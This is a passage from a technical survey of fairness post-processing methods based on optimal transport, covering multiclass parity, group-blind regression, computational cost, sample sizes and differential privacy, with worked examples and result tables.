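The result covers a family of measures, including balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on positive cases and accuracy on negative cases. The threshold for balanced accuracy is the overall share of positive cases. A developer can therefore estimate the fair score once, for example with the 2020 sorting algorithm, and change only the threshold when the measure changes.

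### From probability vectors to corners

With three or more classes, a model gives each person a vector of probabilities, and there is no single way to rank these vectors. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Transports to Wasserstein-Barycenter* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) solved this problem for any number of classes and groups. Previous exact results covered only special cases, such as two classes or two groups.

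For three classes, the possible vectors form a triangle. Each corner, such as (1, 0, 0), stands for certainty about one class, and the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). For k classes, the vectors form the probability simplex, which has k corners. Giving someone a label means moving their vector to a corner.

The transport cost of a move is half the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. Moving (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to the first corner has a transport cost of ½(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5, which is also the probability that the first label is wrong for that person. In general, moving a vector s to corner i has a transport cost of 1 − s_i, so the average transport cost is the classifier's error rate.

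Parity of decisions requires every group to receive the labels at the same rates. These rates form a distribution q on the corners. For a given q, the lowest possible error rate in group a is half the W1 distance from μ_a, the group's distribution of vectors, to q. The lowest error rate of any classifier with parity is therefore

min over q of ½[p₁W1(μ₁, q) + … + p_mW1(μ_m, q)]

for m groups, with W1 measured in L1 distance.

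This is a W1 barycenter problem in which the barycenter may put mass only on the corners. The minimum is the total error rate, whereas the regression formula gave only the added error. The classifier that attains the minimum uses optimal transport to move each group's vectors to the best q.

Requiring equal acceptance rates can cause errors even when the outcomes are known perfectly. Suppose a bank knows exactly who will repay in two equally large groups, and the repayment rates are 50% in one and 30% in the other. Accepting both groups at the same rate then produces an error rate of at least 10%. More generally, when the records determine the outcomes, the formula depends only on how far apart the groups' true class rates are. Zhao and Gordon had already proved this for two groups and two classes.

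### Finding the rates and the labels together

On a sample of people, a linear program can find both q and the transport. It minimises a linear objective subject to linear constraints, and standard software can solve it exactly. Each variable is the amount of one person's mass that goes to one label. The constraints require each person's amounts to add up to that person's full mass, and each label to receive the same share of every group's mass. These shares make up q, so it needs no separate search. To allow a gap of up to α between groups, the user only has to relax the constraints on the shares.

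Take a job site that suggests one of three occupations to each user. Its sample has three people from each of two equally large groups, and the model gives these probabilities:

| Person | Nurse | Teacher | Engineer | Most likely label | Best label under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10% | 10% | 80% | engineer | engineer |
| A2 | 15% | 40% | 45% | engineer | teacher |
| A3 | 40% | 50% | 10% | teacher | nurse |
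| B1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | nurse | nurse |
| B2 | 45% | 40% | 15% | nurse | teacher |
| B3 | 10% | 50% | 40% | teacher | engineer |

Without parity, group A gets two engineers and a teacher, while B gets two nurses and a teacher. Under parity, each group gets one of each, and the expected error rate rises from 41.7% to 46.7%.

Both groups already had the same share of teachers, yet in each group the "teacher" label moves to a different person. Relabelling A2 directly from engineer to nurse would reduce the chance of a correct label by 30 percentage points. Making A2 a teacher and A3 a nurse reduces it by only 5 + 10 = 15 points in total. With two classes, enforcing parity can only move people across a single threshold, but with more classes it can cause chains of relabelling like this one.

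### Labels for new people

The linear program labels only the people in the sample. To extend its solution to others, Xian and colleagues add a group-specific offset to each class probability and pick the class with the highest total. In the example, adding 20 percentage points to "nurse" and subtracting 20 from "engineer" in group A, and doing the reverse in group B, reproduces all six labels. A new user with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% would be labelled a nurse in A and an engineer in B.

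The boundary between two labels is a straight line perpendicular to the edge joining their corners. With three classes, the boundaries meet at a point and form a Y. Choosing the most likely class puts this point at the centre of the triangle. The offsets for group A move it to about (13%, 33%, 53%), which enlarges the nurse region and shrinks the engineer region. To find the point, the algorithm measures how far the vectors that the linear program sent to each corner extend towards the other corners. It then places the boundaries in the remaining space, as far as possible from the vectors on either side.

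Xian and colleagues prove that suitable boundaries always exist. If no probability mass lies on the boundaries, as with a continuous distribution of vectors, the optimal transport map is also unique. The usual theorems do not cover this case, because they require a strictly convex cost and L1 distance is not strictly convex. On a sample from such a distribution, the boundary rule differs from the linear program for at most k(k − 1)/2 people per group.

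Adding a little random noise breaks ties, as in the 2020 sorting algorithm, but people with identical records may then get different labels. Xian and Zhao (2024) acknowledge in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that this can seem unfair, and suggest omitting the noise and accepting approximate parity.

### Imperfect models and small groups

In practice, a model only estimates the class probabilities. If the distributions of the model's outputs are known, the method still achieves parity, however bad the estimates are. Its error rate exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most the average L1 distance between the estimated and true probability vectors. For two classes, if the estimated probability is off by 5 percentage points on average, the bound is 10 points.

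A model is calibrated within a group if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 70% of members given a 70% chance of being nurses are nurses. Xian and colleagues also show that for such a model, their method finds the best fair classifier that uses only the model's output and the group. But a calibrated model can be uninformative, such as one that gives every member of a group the same vector of average class rates and so doesn't distinguish between them. If a model isn't calibrated, the developer can calibrate it first, but this requires records with known outcomes, which the transport itself doesn't need.

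Adding fairness during training can work better than post-processing. Xian and Zhao cite a construction by Woodworth and colleagues in which post-processing does worse because the available models are too restricted to represent the true probabilities. They also cite Cruz and Hardt's tests on real data, in which post-processing gave better trade-offs.

The method also has to estimate the transport from a sample. Let n be the number of people from the smallest group. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and assuming a calibrated model with continuous outputs, the extra error from sampling is at most about

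√(k/n) + k²/n,

and the extra gap in label rates is at most about √(k/n) + k/n. For large samples, doubling the number of classes therefore doubles the number of people needed from each group. For 28 occupations, k²/n is the larger term in the error bound until the smallest group has about 22,000 people. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample has to be 100 times as large as the number of people needed from that group.

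These requirements are still modest compared with those for estimating a W1 distance between general distributions of vectors, which would take a sample that grows exponentially with k. Xian and colleagues avoid this growth because their rule has only k − 1 offsets to set for each group.

### Tests on income, crime and occupations

The 2022 version of the paper reports tests on Adult, Communities and Crime (this time with five crime levels), and BiosBias, where the model predicts from a short biography which of 28 occupations a person has. The base predictors were linear models, except on BiosBias, where the team used the language model BERT. The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups with equal weight. The gap is the smallest share of one group's labels that would have to change for its rates to match another group's, measured for the two groups that differ most.

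| Dataset | Groups | Classes | Accuracy | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 2 | 2 | 86.35% → 84.34% | 15.6 → 0.01 |
| Adult, race | 5 | 2 | 86.97% → 85.55% | 16.6 → 2.4 |
| Adult, gender and race | 10 | 2 | 88.22% → 86.45% | 27.5 → 5.9 |
| Communities and Crime | 4 | 5 | 67.36% → 60.72% | 53.2 → 14.1 |
| BiosBias, gender | 2 | 28 | 85.86% → 80.68% | 28.6 → 13.6 |

On Adult, the method removed most of the gap and lost about 2 points of accuracy or less. The remaining gap was larger when the groups were smaller and more numerous, as the theory predicts. The gap of 0.01 for gender must be partly luck, because Adult's usual test set has about 15,000 people, and even a perfectly fair classifier would typically show a gap of around half a point on a set that size.

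The BiosBias result is weaker, since nearly half of the gap remained. Xian and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small for 28 classes or that the vectors were not continuously distributed. They set aside only 5% of the training data for post-processing, about 12,800 biographies. Sampling error alone would leave a gap of roughly 4 points at most, so ties and near-ties probably contributed more. Ties can arise when the model's raw outputs fall outside the simplex, because moving them back can put many of them on exactly the same corner.

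The 2023 version set aside 35% of the biographies for post-processing and added ACSIncome, a larger successor to Adult with about 1.66 million records. It used ACSIncome for a two-class test by gender and for a test with five income brackets and five racial groups. The base predictors for all datasets were now logistic regressions, and BERT was used to process the biographies.

The comparison was with FairProjection, a method by Alghamdi and colleagues that returns adjusted class probabilities instead of labels. It looks for the probabilities closest to the model's own that satisfy a fairness constraint, which may not give the most accurate labels. Xian and colleagues present the accuracy comparison only as curves, but they give exact running times for the strictest fairness setting:

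| Dataset | Groups, classes | People in the post-processing sample | Linear program | FairProjection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 4, 5 | 698 | 0.38 s | 13 s |
| Adult | 2, 2 | 17,095 | 0.43 s | 15 s |
| ACSIncome | 2, 2 | 116,515 | 2.56 s | 33 s |
| ACSIncome | 5, 5 | 116,515 | 109 s | 38 s |
| BiosBias | 2, 28 | 137,698 | 797 s | 99 s |

The linear program ran on a single processor core and FairProjection on a graphics card, so their running times aren't directly comparable. The linear program has one variable for every combination of person and label, about 3.9 million for BiosBias. Thirteen minutes is acceptable for a correction that a company computes once, but a much larger sample or more classes could make the linear program impractical.

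Xian and Zhao later developed a more general method, LinearPost, which includes the 2022 linear program as a special case. It also covers criteria that compare error rates between groups, and can work without knowing a person's group at prediction time. It obtains the offsets directly from the dual values of a linear program's fairness constraints. Xian and Zhao report better results than existing methods when the fairness requirement is strict. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) used the method of Xian and colleagues as a baseline on three datasets. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* credits Xian and colleagues with characterising the optimal post-processing rule for many groups and classes.

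### Fair labels without fair scores

The method can handle vectors because the mass can go to only k destinations, all known in advance. The target is therefore a list of k rates, and a few offsets per group are enough to meet them. In regression, the shared distribution can spread over infinitely many values, and finding it with the formula requires CDFs and quantile functions, which depend on sorting the values. Classification with many classes avoids sorting because it only has to match the k rates.

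However, only the final labels satisfy parity. The job site's offsets give each group one nurse, one teacher and one engineer, but the adjusted vectors still differ between the groups. If the site suggested each person's two highest-scoring occupations instead of one, it would suggest "nurse" to everyone in A but only a third of B. It would have to solve a new problem to restore parity. With two classes, one fair score satisfies parity at every cutoff, but extending this result to vectors would require the groups to have the same distribution of vectors.

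## 2024 to 2026: predictors that may not see the group

The rank formula for regression and the offsets for class labels both require each person's group. Suppose an exam board predicts marks out of 100 for two equally large groups, and the predictions are uniform from 0 to 100 in group A and from 50 to 100 in group B. A student with a predicted mark of 75 has rank 0.75 in A but only 0.5 in B, so the rank formula gives 81.25 to a member of A and 62.5 to a member of B. If the board doesn't know the student's group, it can't tell which CDF to apply.

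*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, by Vincent Divol and Solenne Gaucher, gives two reasons why a predictor may have to work without the group: the information may be missing at prediction time, or the law may forbid using it. The legal limits vary by country and kind of decision.

Generali Lince and colleagues prove that guessing the group and applying the formula to the guess can fail, using an example equivalent to the exam board's. Everyone below 50 is in A, and two thirds of the students above 50 are in B, so the best guess is A below 50 and B above. Members of A above 50 then get the correction meant for B. After correction, 25% of A and 50% of B have scores of at least 62.5, and the KS distance falls only from 0.5 to 0.25.

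### Two numbers for each person

Divol and Gaucher's paper, a 2024 preprint that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, characterises the best group-blind predictor for two groups and squared error. It depends on a person's record only through two numbers. One is h, the average outcome among people with that record. The other, d, reflects how much more common the record is in one group than in the other. It is proportional to

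P(A | record)/p_A − P(B | record)/p_B,

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. It is zero if the record is equally common in both groups.

To see why d matters, suppose groups A and B are equally large and 100 people share the same record, 75 from A and 25 from B. A group-blind predictor must treat all 100 alike, so the 25 members of B offset 25 members of A, and only the surplus of 50 members of A affects parity. Demographic parity holds exactly when A's surplus and B's surplus, each taken over all records, have the same distribution of predictions.

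Now compare two people who both have h = 30. People with the first person's record are in A 75% of the time, and people with the second person's record 60% of the time, so d is 1 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Raising either prediction to 32 adds 4 to the squared error. But 100 people like the second contain a surplus of only 20 members of A. Moving one surplus member of A therefore means moving two people of the first kind, at a total cost of 8, or five of the second kind, at a cost of 20. Up to a constant factor, the cost of moving surplus from h to y is

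(h − y)²/|d|.

The best fair predictor moves both surpluses to a common distribution at the lowest total cost. Finding it is again a barycenter problem whose target is a distribution on a line, but each starting point now has two coordinates, h and d.

When the solution pairs a record from A's surplus with one from B's, both get the average of their two h values, weighted by 1/|d|. The record that is weaker evidence of group membership has the smaller |d|, so its prediction moves less. In the exam example, d is 2 below 50 and −2/3 above. Because d is constant on each side, the optimal pairing preserves order, matching 20 with 70, 30 with 80 and so on. The records at 20 and 70 both get (0.5 × 20 + 1.5 × 70)/2 = 57.5. All predictions below 50 rise by 37.5 and all those above fall by 12.5, so both groups' predictions are uniform from 37.5 to 87.5.

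This adds 469 to the squared error, compared with 208 for the group-aware formula and 677 for giving everyone the same mark. If records fully determine the group, as in the salary example, the solution reduces to the 2020 formula, and not seeing the group adds no further error.

In general d varies from person to person, so sorting by h no longer finds the best pairing, and there is no explicit formula. Divol and Gaucher prove that a unique best predictor still exists and requires no random draws, provided that outcomes have a finite variance and no curve of the form h = F(d) contains a positive share of either surplus. The condition on curves replaces the earlier requirement that predictions within a group don't tie, and it holds whenever h and d have a joint density. It can fail if a single feature in the records, such as years of experience, determines both h and d.

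### What group-blindness costs

In the exam example, a student with a predicted mark of 49 gets 86.5, while one with 51 gets 38.5, and both could be members of A. Divol and Gaucher prove that if the original regression is unfair and every record could come from either group, no group-blind predictor with parity can keep everyone in order within their group. If one did, its outputs would be the same strictly increasing function of h for both groups. Since parity gives those outputs the same distribution in both groups, h would have the same distribution in both groups too, which contradicts the assumption that the original regression is unfair.

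The predictor also relies on d, which is effectively an estimate of the group. A feature unrelated to the outcome can change someone's prediction because it is more common in one group. The predictor may also lower the prediction for a highly qualified member of a disadvantaged group whose record resembles those of the other group. Divol and Gaucher describe this as indirect disparate treatment, which is a problem if the group was hidden to prevent disparate treatment.

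The error that exact parity adds to a group-blind predictor need not shrink as the groups become more alike. Suppose predicted marks are uniform from 0 to 100 overall, and A makes up 51% of the students below 50 and 49% of those above. The KS distance between the groups is only 0.02, and the group-aware formula would add about 0.3 to the squared error. The best group-blind predictor raises every mark below 50 by 25 and lowers every mark above 50 by 25, which adds 625. It would make the same changes if the shares were 99% and 1%, because multiplying every d by the same factor doesn't affect which changes add the least error.

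Generali Lince and colleagues saw something similar in simulations. When the features revealed very little about the group, the predictions of their exactly fair group-blind predictor shrank towards the overall average and had a large error. Exact parity is therefore a poor target for a group-blind predictor when the original disparity is small.

### When one score works for every cutoff

A bank that can use each applicant's group can compute one fair score and apply any cutoff to it. If the bank can't use the group, this works only under a condition called nestedness.

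For a cutoff y, the most accurate group-blind classifier with parity of decisions accepts everyone with

h ≥ y + κd,

where κ is chosen to equalise the acceptance rates and may change with y. The problem is nested if raising the cutoff never turns a rejection into an acceptance. In that case, the best fair regression gives each person the highest cutoff at which they would be accepted, and thresholding it gives the best fair classifier at every cutoff. If the problem isn't nested, thresholding the best fair regression gives a suboptimal classifier for at least one cutoff. Group-aware problems are always nested.

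Here is a counterexample by Divol and Gaucher, rescaled to describe 600 loan applicants, half from each group:

| Applicants | From A, from B | Chance of repaying | Cutoff of 50% | Cutoff of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80, 20 | 80–90% | reject | accept |
| 200 | 130, 70 | 70–80% | accept | reject |
| 100 | 20, 80 | 80–90% | accept | accept |
| 200 | 70, 130 | 20–30% | reject | reject |

At either cutoff, the bank wants the 100 good applicants who come mostly from B. To keep the rates equal, it has to accept 60 more members of A than of B from the other rows. The first and second rows each provide that surplus, but accepting both would force the bank to accept the last row as well, where most people would default. With a cutoff of 50%, the bank accepts the second row because its 200 applicants are worth more than the 100 in the first. With a cutoff of 80%, lending to the second row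 loses money, so the bank accepts the first row instead.

So the first 100 applicants fail the lenient test but pass the strict one, and no single score can reproduce that. A bank that expects to change its cutoff would have to solve the problem again each time, and explain to some applicants why they were approved only under the stricter cutoff.

### A grid of possible predictions

Divol and Gaucher describe the best predictor but leave its estimation from data to later work. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, had already taken a more computational approach that also handles more than two groups. They restrict predictions to a grid of 2L + 1 equally spaced values and allow the predictor to be randomized. Parity then requires each grid value to have the same probability in every group. Both this requirement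 and the expected squared error are linear in the prediction probabilities.

The resulting linear program can be very large, so they add an entropy term, which favours spreading the probability over several values. The probability of predicting y for a given record then has an explicit form, proportional to

exp(β[a_y − (h − y)²]).

Here β controls how concentrated the choice is. The adjustment a_y makes the rule more or less likely to choose the value y for this record, depending on the estimated probability that the person belongs to each group. With all adjustments at zero, the rule is most likely to choose the grid value closest to h, which is accurate but unfair.

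The algorithm learns the adjustments by stochastic gradient descent, updating them after each new record. This step requires neither the outcome nor the group, and the company can discard each record afterwards. However, the algorithm needs two models already trained on labelled data, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the group, so somebody must have recorded the group for at least some people.

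If both models are exact, the violation of parity beyond the chosen tolerance shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T records, and so does the extra error relative to the best deterministic predictor that meets a KS limit of half the tolerance. The theory sets L to √T, so with 10,000 records the grid has 201 values. For two groups, the leading term of the fairness bound requires about 50 times as many records when one group is 1% of the population as when the groups are the same size.

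The tolerance applies to each grid value separately, so small gaps can add up. With 201 values and the tolerance of 1/256 used in the tests, a group's CDF could differ from the population's by as much as 0.39.

A more serious weakness is that fairness now depends on how accurately a model estimates group membership. The 2020 algorithm comes close to parity with any base predictor because it uses the true group labels. Here, errors in the estimated group probabilities, divided by each group's share of the population, add to the bound on unfairness. If the probabilities are off by 5 percentage points, the bound rises by about 0.14 for two equally large groups and by about 0.5 if one group makes up 10% of the population.

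Chzhen and colleagues tested the method on law school grades and on crime rates in US communities, comparing white with non-white students and communities. They used 40% of the data to train a linear regression and a logistic regression, another 40%, without labels, for the correction, and the remaining 20% for testing. Going through the unlabelled records several times improved the results significantly, although the guarantee assumes a fresh record at each step.

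### Partial parity without the group

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, the May 2026 paper by Generali Lince and colleagues, turns the two-number description into a practical algorithm called FAUST. It also allows partial parity by minimising the added squared error plus λ times a measure of unfairness. In the W2 version, this measure is based on the squared W2 distance between the predictions for the two surpluses. The measure is never smaller than the squared W2 distance between the groups' own predictions.

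The solution again pairs records from the two surpluses. If a pair has d₁ and d₂, the gap between their predictions shrinks by the factor

1/(1 + λ(|d₁| + |d₂|)).

In the original exam example, λ = 3/8 halves every gap. The student at 20 moves to 38.75 and the one at 70 to 63.75, each halfway to 57.5. In the example with shares of 51% and 49%, the same λ closes only about 3% of each gap, so the penalty avoids the very large corrections that exact parity requires when groups barely differ. The penalty closes more of the gap for pairs whose records are stronger evidence of their groups, whereas the group-aware rule shrinks all gaps equally.

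FAUST estimates h and d for a sample of people, solves the pairing problem with standard optimal transport software, and computes each person's new prediction. To handle people outside the sample, it then trains a random forest to predict these corrected values from h and d. The forest smooths sudden jumps, such as the one at 50 in the exam example, so exact parity in the sample may not hold for new people.

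The tests covered the law school, crime and Adult data, with ten random splits each. FAUST with the W2 penalty reportedly matched or beat the grid method's trade-off between error and fairness. Correcting for a guessed group did worse than the grid method on the crime data. A third alternative, which adds a correction learned by a small neural network, became unstable and failed to reach parity when the fairness penalty was high. FAUST ran up to 28 times faster than the grid method and processed 200,000 people in seconds by solving the pairing problem in small batches.

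These results make FAUST the more practical choice for two groups. But it has no finite-sample guarantee, and extending it to more groups is still an open problem, so the grid method remains useful when a guarantee is needed or there are more than two groups.

### Parity at each level of ability

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, also from May 2026, Generali Lince and colleagues return to predictors that take the group as an input. Their method, described earlier, depends on a different hidden variable, a person's underlying ability, and applies a separate barycenter at each ability level.

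The theory assumes that the rule for recovering ability from a person's record and group is known. In practice someone has to estimate that rule, and the fairness guarantee doesn't cover errors in the estimate.

Even when ability is known, few people share exactly the same value, so the method divides ability into L intervals and applies the sorting algorithm within each. Each interval mixes people of different ability, which causes an error of order 1/L. Narrowing the intervals reduces this error but leaves fewer people for estimating each CDF, which causes an error of order √(L/n) for a sample of n people. The two errors balance when L is about n^(1/3), and unfairness then shrinks like n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms. Reducing unfairness tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many people, compared with at most about 100 times for ordinary demographic parity. Generali Lince and colleagues prove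 that no method can estimate the best counterfactually fair predictor at a faster rate in the worst case.

To choose L, the user must also know how quickly the distribution of predictions changes with ability. Suppose there are two groups, ability runs from 0 to 1, and no CDF changes by more than ability does. The published rule then divides 10,000 people into 15 intervals. In this setting, the guaranteed bound on unfairness stays above the largest possible value until the sample reaches about 2.6 million people, so it is uninformative for 10,000.

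## 2020 to 2026: what the CDF and quantile steps cost on a line

For a single output, the barycenter method only ranks people and looks up values. But Xu and Strohmer (2022) write in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* that "Both the coupling and the inverse of the cdf are computationally expensive." The coupling matches people of equal rank in different groups, and the inverse is the quantile function. By contrast, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) list "low computational cost" as an advantage of post-processing in *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing*.

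### Sorting and lookup

The running time supports Li and colleagues. The company sorts the N predictions once, which takes on the order of N log N steps according to Chzhen and colleagues. Finding a new person's rank then takes about log N steps.

Suppose the company stores a million predictions, split equally between two groups. Each group has a rank half and a quantile half, so there are four lists of 250,000. Sorting them takes about 18 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second. For a new person, a binary search compares the prediction with the middle value in their group's rank half, discards the side that can't contain its position, and repeats. This gives the rank after about 18 comparisons, and the company then reads one value from each group's quantile half. Running the base predictor usually takes far more computation. The random forests in the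 2020 tests had 1,000 trees, and each prediction used all of them.

Xu and Strohmer propose shifting and rescaling each group's outputs instead. With one output, this requires only a mean and a standard deviation per group. Avoiding the sorting saves a fraction of a second, but the groups' adjusted distributions match exactly only if the originals differed just in location and spread.

Xu and Strohmer also find partial corrections cumbersome because the inverse CDF has no explicit form. With one output, however, the best partial correction is a weighted average of the original and the fair prediction. A company that changes its tolerance for unfairness only has to change the weights. Methods that build fairness into training typically require retraining when the tolerance changes, as Li and colleagues point out.

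Their objection is much stronger for models with several outputs, where sorting is not available.

### What the company has to keep and update

A million stored predictions take up about 8 megabytes, so memory is not a problem. If only a few cutoffs matter, the company could impose a finite set of quantile conditions, which Charpentier and colleagues recommend partly because they are computationally simple.

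Having to keep each person's group is a bigger burden. Xu and Strohmer note that the group has to stay with every record until the final correction, which creates a risk of leaks. This requirement can also defeat the purpose of the correction when one organisation passes its results to another. Suppose a bank corrects its income predictions and sends them to an insurer, which combines them with other data about the same people. The insurer's predictions may differ between groups again, and to correct them the insurer needs everyone's group, which the bank may have wanted to withhold.

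The stored lists are also specific to one version of the model. In the salary example, suppose an update raises every prediction in B by 1 (thousand), but the company keeps the old lists. Most people in B then get a rank that is 0.1 too high and a fair salary that is 1.6 too high, and the KS distance rises from 0 to 0.1. A change in the population can cause the same kind of error even if the model isn't updated.

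Xu and Strohmer add that a developer who wants to compare the fair versions of several models must repeat the correction for each. For 100 models and a million people, this means about 1.8 billion comparisons, which is still modest and would probably take less time than running the models themselves.

### The smallest group sets the sample size

Collecting enough data can take far more resources than the computation. The 2020 bound on the expected KS distance is 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of unlabelled people sampled from the smaller group. To guarantee an expected KS distance of at most 0.05, the company needs about 14,400 unlabelled people from each group.

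The actual distance is usually much smaller than this upper bound. For two samples of equal size without ties, standard large-sample theory gives an expected distance of about 1.74/√N.

| Expected KS distance | People per group, guaranteed bound | People per group, large-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3,600 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 14,400 | 1,200 |
| 0.02 | 90,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.01 | 360,000 | 30,000 |

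The 2020 results on US crime data fit the large-sample estimate well. If Chzhen and colleagues used all of the training data for the correction, the smaller group had about 680 people. For a group of that size, the bound is 0.23 and the large-sample estimate, including chance variation in the test data, is about 0.10. The measured values ranged from 0.08 to 0.12.

The company can sample each group separately, so a small group doesn't require a huge total sample. This works because the algorithm estimates the groups' population shares from other data.

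Combining attributes requires more data. Two sexes, five ethnic categories and four age bands make 40 groups. At 14,400 people per group, that would require 576,000 people, and some combinations may be too rare to reach 14,400. *EquiPy* (2025) presents a Python package that corrects several attributes in sequence, and defines CDFs for each attribute separately as well as for combinations. Ranking people within the groups of one attribute at a time would require only 11 groups in this example, each larger than the combinations it contains.

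Parity for each attribute does not imply parity for their combinations. For example, if older men and younger women have high predictions while younger men and older women have low ones, the distribution of predictions can still be the same for both sexes and for both age bands.

### Ties and identical people

A single decision tree gives the same prediction to everyone who reaches the same leaf, so a tree with 20 leaves can make only 20 different predictions.

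Suppose the middle of group B, from rank 0.4 to rank 0.7, shares a leaf with a predicted salary of 15.5, and all other predictions in the salary example stay the same. The fair salaries at those ranks run from 23.0 to 26.6. As in the earlier case where everyone in B was tied, exact parity requires the company to spread them over that range at random. If the company instead paid them all the average, 24.8, the KS distance would be 0.15, half of the 30% of B who are tied.

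The company can save each person's random number, so asking twice gives the same answer. But two people with identical records could still get salaries that differ by as much as 3.6.

### Sorting again for every tree

Using ranks during training causes other problems. Every update changes the predictions, so the algorithm must sort them again. The estimated rank is also a step function of the prediction, flat between stored values and jumping at each one. Its slope is therefore zero or undefined, so the training algorithm cannot use it to choose a direction for the next update.

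*OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, July 2026) gets around this for gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small trees. Each new tree uses the slope and curvature of the loss at every person's current prediction. The method adds a penalty proportional to the squared W2 distance between the groups' predictions.

The slope of this penalty does not require the slope of the rank. If nobody is tied, a tiny change in one prediction doesn't alter who is matched with whom. For a person with prediction z in a group of n people, the slope of the squared W2 distance is therefore

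2(z − T(z))/n,

where T(z) is the prediction at the same rank in the other group. The curvature is 2/n. In the salary example, the member of B at 15 is matched with 30, so the penalty pushes that prediction up.

With ties, the slope depends on the direction of the change. Suppose four members of B are tied at 15 and matched with members of A at 22, 26, 34 and 38. Raising one of the four predictions slightly makes that person the highest of the four, matched with 38, while lowering it makes them the lowest, matched with 22. Shilova and colleagues use the slope for an upward change. They argue that the two slopes converge as the sample grows, which is true because both contain a factor of 1/n and shrink anyway. But if a fixed share of the group stays tied, the two possible partners remain just as far apart. Adding more trees should help, since two people stay tied only if their leaves add up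 to the same prediction.

The method finds T(z) using approximate CDFs instead of computing the full coupling. This is faster because a coupling between two groups of 500,000 has 250 billion entries.

Shilova and colleagues measured running times on FairJob, a dataset of over a million records, using a workstation with 16 processor cores. The model predicts whether someone will interact with an advert, and the groups are based on a proxy for gender. In the table, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions.

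| Method | Time | AUC | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12 s | 79.4% | 1.35 |
| OT-FairBoost | 243 s | 82.0% | 1.30 |
| Post-processing, W2 barycenter | 245 s | 79.1% | 0.99 |
| Post-processing, W1 linear program | 861 s | 76.3% | 0.86 |

The 245 seconds for W2 post-processing probably reflect how the software works rather than slow ranking, so they give Xu and Strohmer little support. Sorting a million numbers takes less than a second, which can't explain nearly four minutes of extra time. The implementation also has a penalty weight to tune, which the exact formula lacks, so it probably solves a more general optimisation problem.

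OT-FairBoost took about 20 times as long as the uncorrected model, which is tolerable for a model that the company trains occasionally. Its fairness gain on FairJob is less clear. The ratio of the two groups' positive rates rose from 0.81 to 0.94, but the gap between them hardly changed. This implies that positive decisions became about three times as common, which brings the ratio closer to 1 even if the gap stays the same.

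OT-FairBoost did better in regression on crime data, where it reduced the KS distance from 0.67 to 0.10 and raised the average absolute error from 0.090 to 0.133. W2 post-processing reached a KS distance of 0.06 with an error of 0.140. Shilova and colleagues rank OT-FairBoost first on a combined score, 89.7 to 89.1, but this difference is smaller than the variation between test runs. OT-FairBoost's more important advantage is that it doesn't need the person's group at prediction time.

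### Noise that hides individuals

The method of Xian and colleagues replaces the sorted lists with noisy histograms to guarantee differential privacy. Replacing one person in the sample can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. This factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and 1.1 for ε = 0.1.

The noise in each bin is drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/(nε) for a sample of n people. The noise can make some shares negative, so that a group's estimated CDF falls in places. The algorithm replaces such a CDF with a nearby curve that never falls and stays between 0 and 1. A linear program then finds the barycenter on the bins and the transport to it. Each new prediction moves from its own bin to a target bin, which is chosen at random if the transport splits the bin's mass. The steps after the noise is added use only the noisy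 shares, so they cannot weaken the privacy guarantee.

The noise is equivalent to about 2/ε people per bin, whatever the sample size. If the smallest group has 1,000 people in 50 bins, the average bin holds 20, and chance makes a bin's count vary by 4 or 5. At ε = 1, the noise is about 2 people and adds little to that variation, but at ε = 0.1 it is about 20 people, as large as the average count.

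Xian and colleagues also bound the method's error and unfairness. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for k bins, m groups and predictions within a range of length 1, the extra squared error is at most about

√(km/n) + km/(nε) + 1/k,

plus a term for the inaccuracy of the base predictor. The three terms come from sampling, privacy noise and rounding to bins. For a smallest group of n₀ people, the KS distance exceeds the chosen tolerance by at most about

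√(k/n₀) + √k/(n₀ε).

Rounding appears only in the error bound, so fewer bins always favour fairness. When the noise is small, the best number of bins k for accuracy grows like n^(1/3), which is about 22 for n = 10,000 people. In the error bound, the privacy term is smaller than the sampling term once the smallest group has more than about k/ε² people. With 36 bins, that threshold is 36 people for ε = 1 and 3,600 for ε = 0.1.

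The tests used data on US crime rates and on law students' undergraduate grades. To isolate the effect of post-processing, Xian and colleagues applied the method to the true outcomes, as if a perfect model had predicted them. Although the smallest groups had only 679 and 628 training examples, ε barely affected the results unless it was very small or the number of bins was very large. On the law data with ε = 0.1, 36 bins gave a better trade-off than 60 almost everywhere.

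Aiming for exact parity could raise the error without improving fairness, because the method fitted the noise. The KS distance was exactly zero only with a single bin, where the squared error was 0.68 on grades from 1 to 4. Some of that error is probably avoidable, since a single bin predicts the midpoint of the scale rather than the average grade.

With k bins, the linear program has about k² variables per group, or 32,400 when k is 180. Solving it takes more computation than sorting a small sample, but the amount doesn't grow with the number of people. The privacy guarantee covers only the sample used for post-processing, so the developer must also train the base predictor privately. Trying many values of k on the same data can also leak information.

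### Editing weights instead of ranking people

Zuo and colleagues avoid CDFs by editing the weights of a trained neural network. Their method uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions and gives each a strength, called its singular value.

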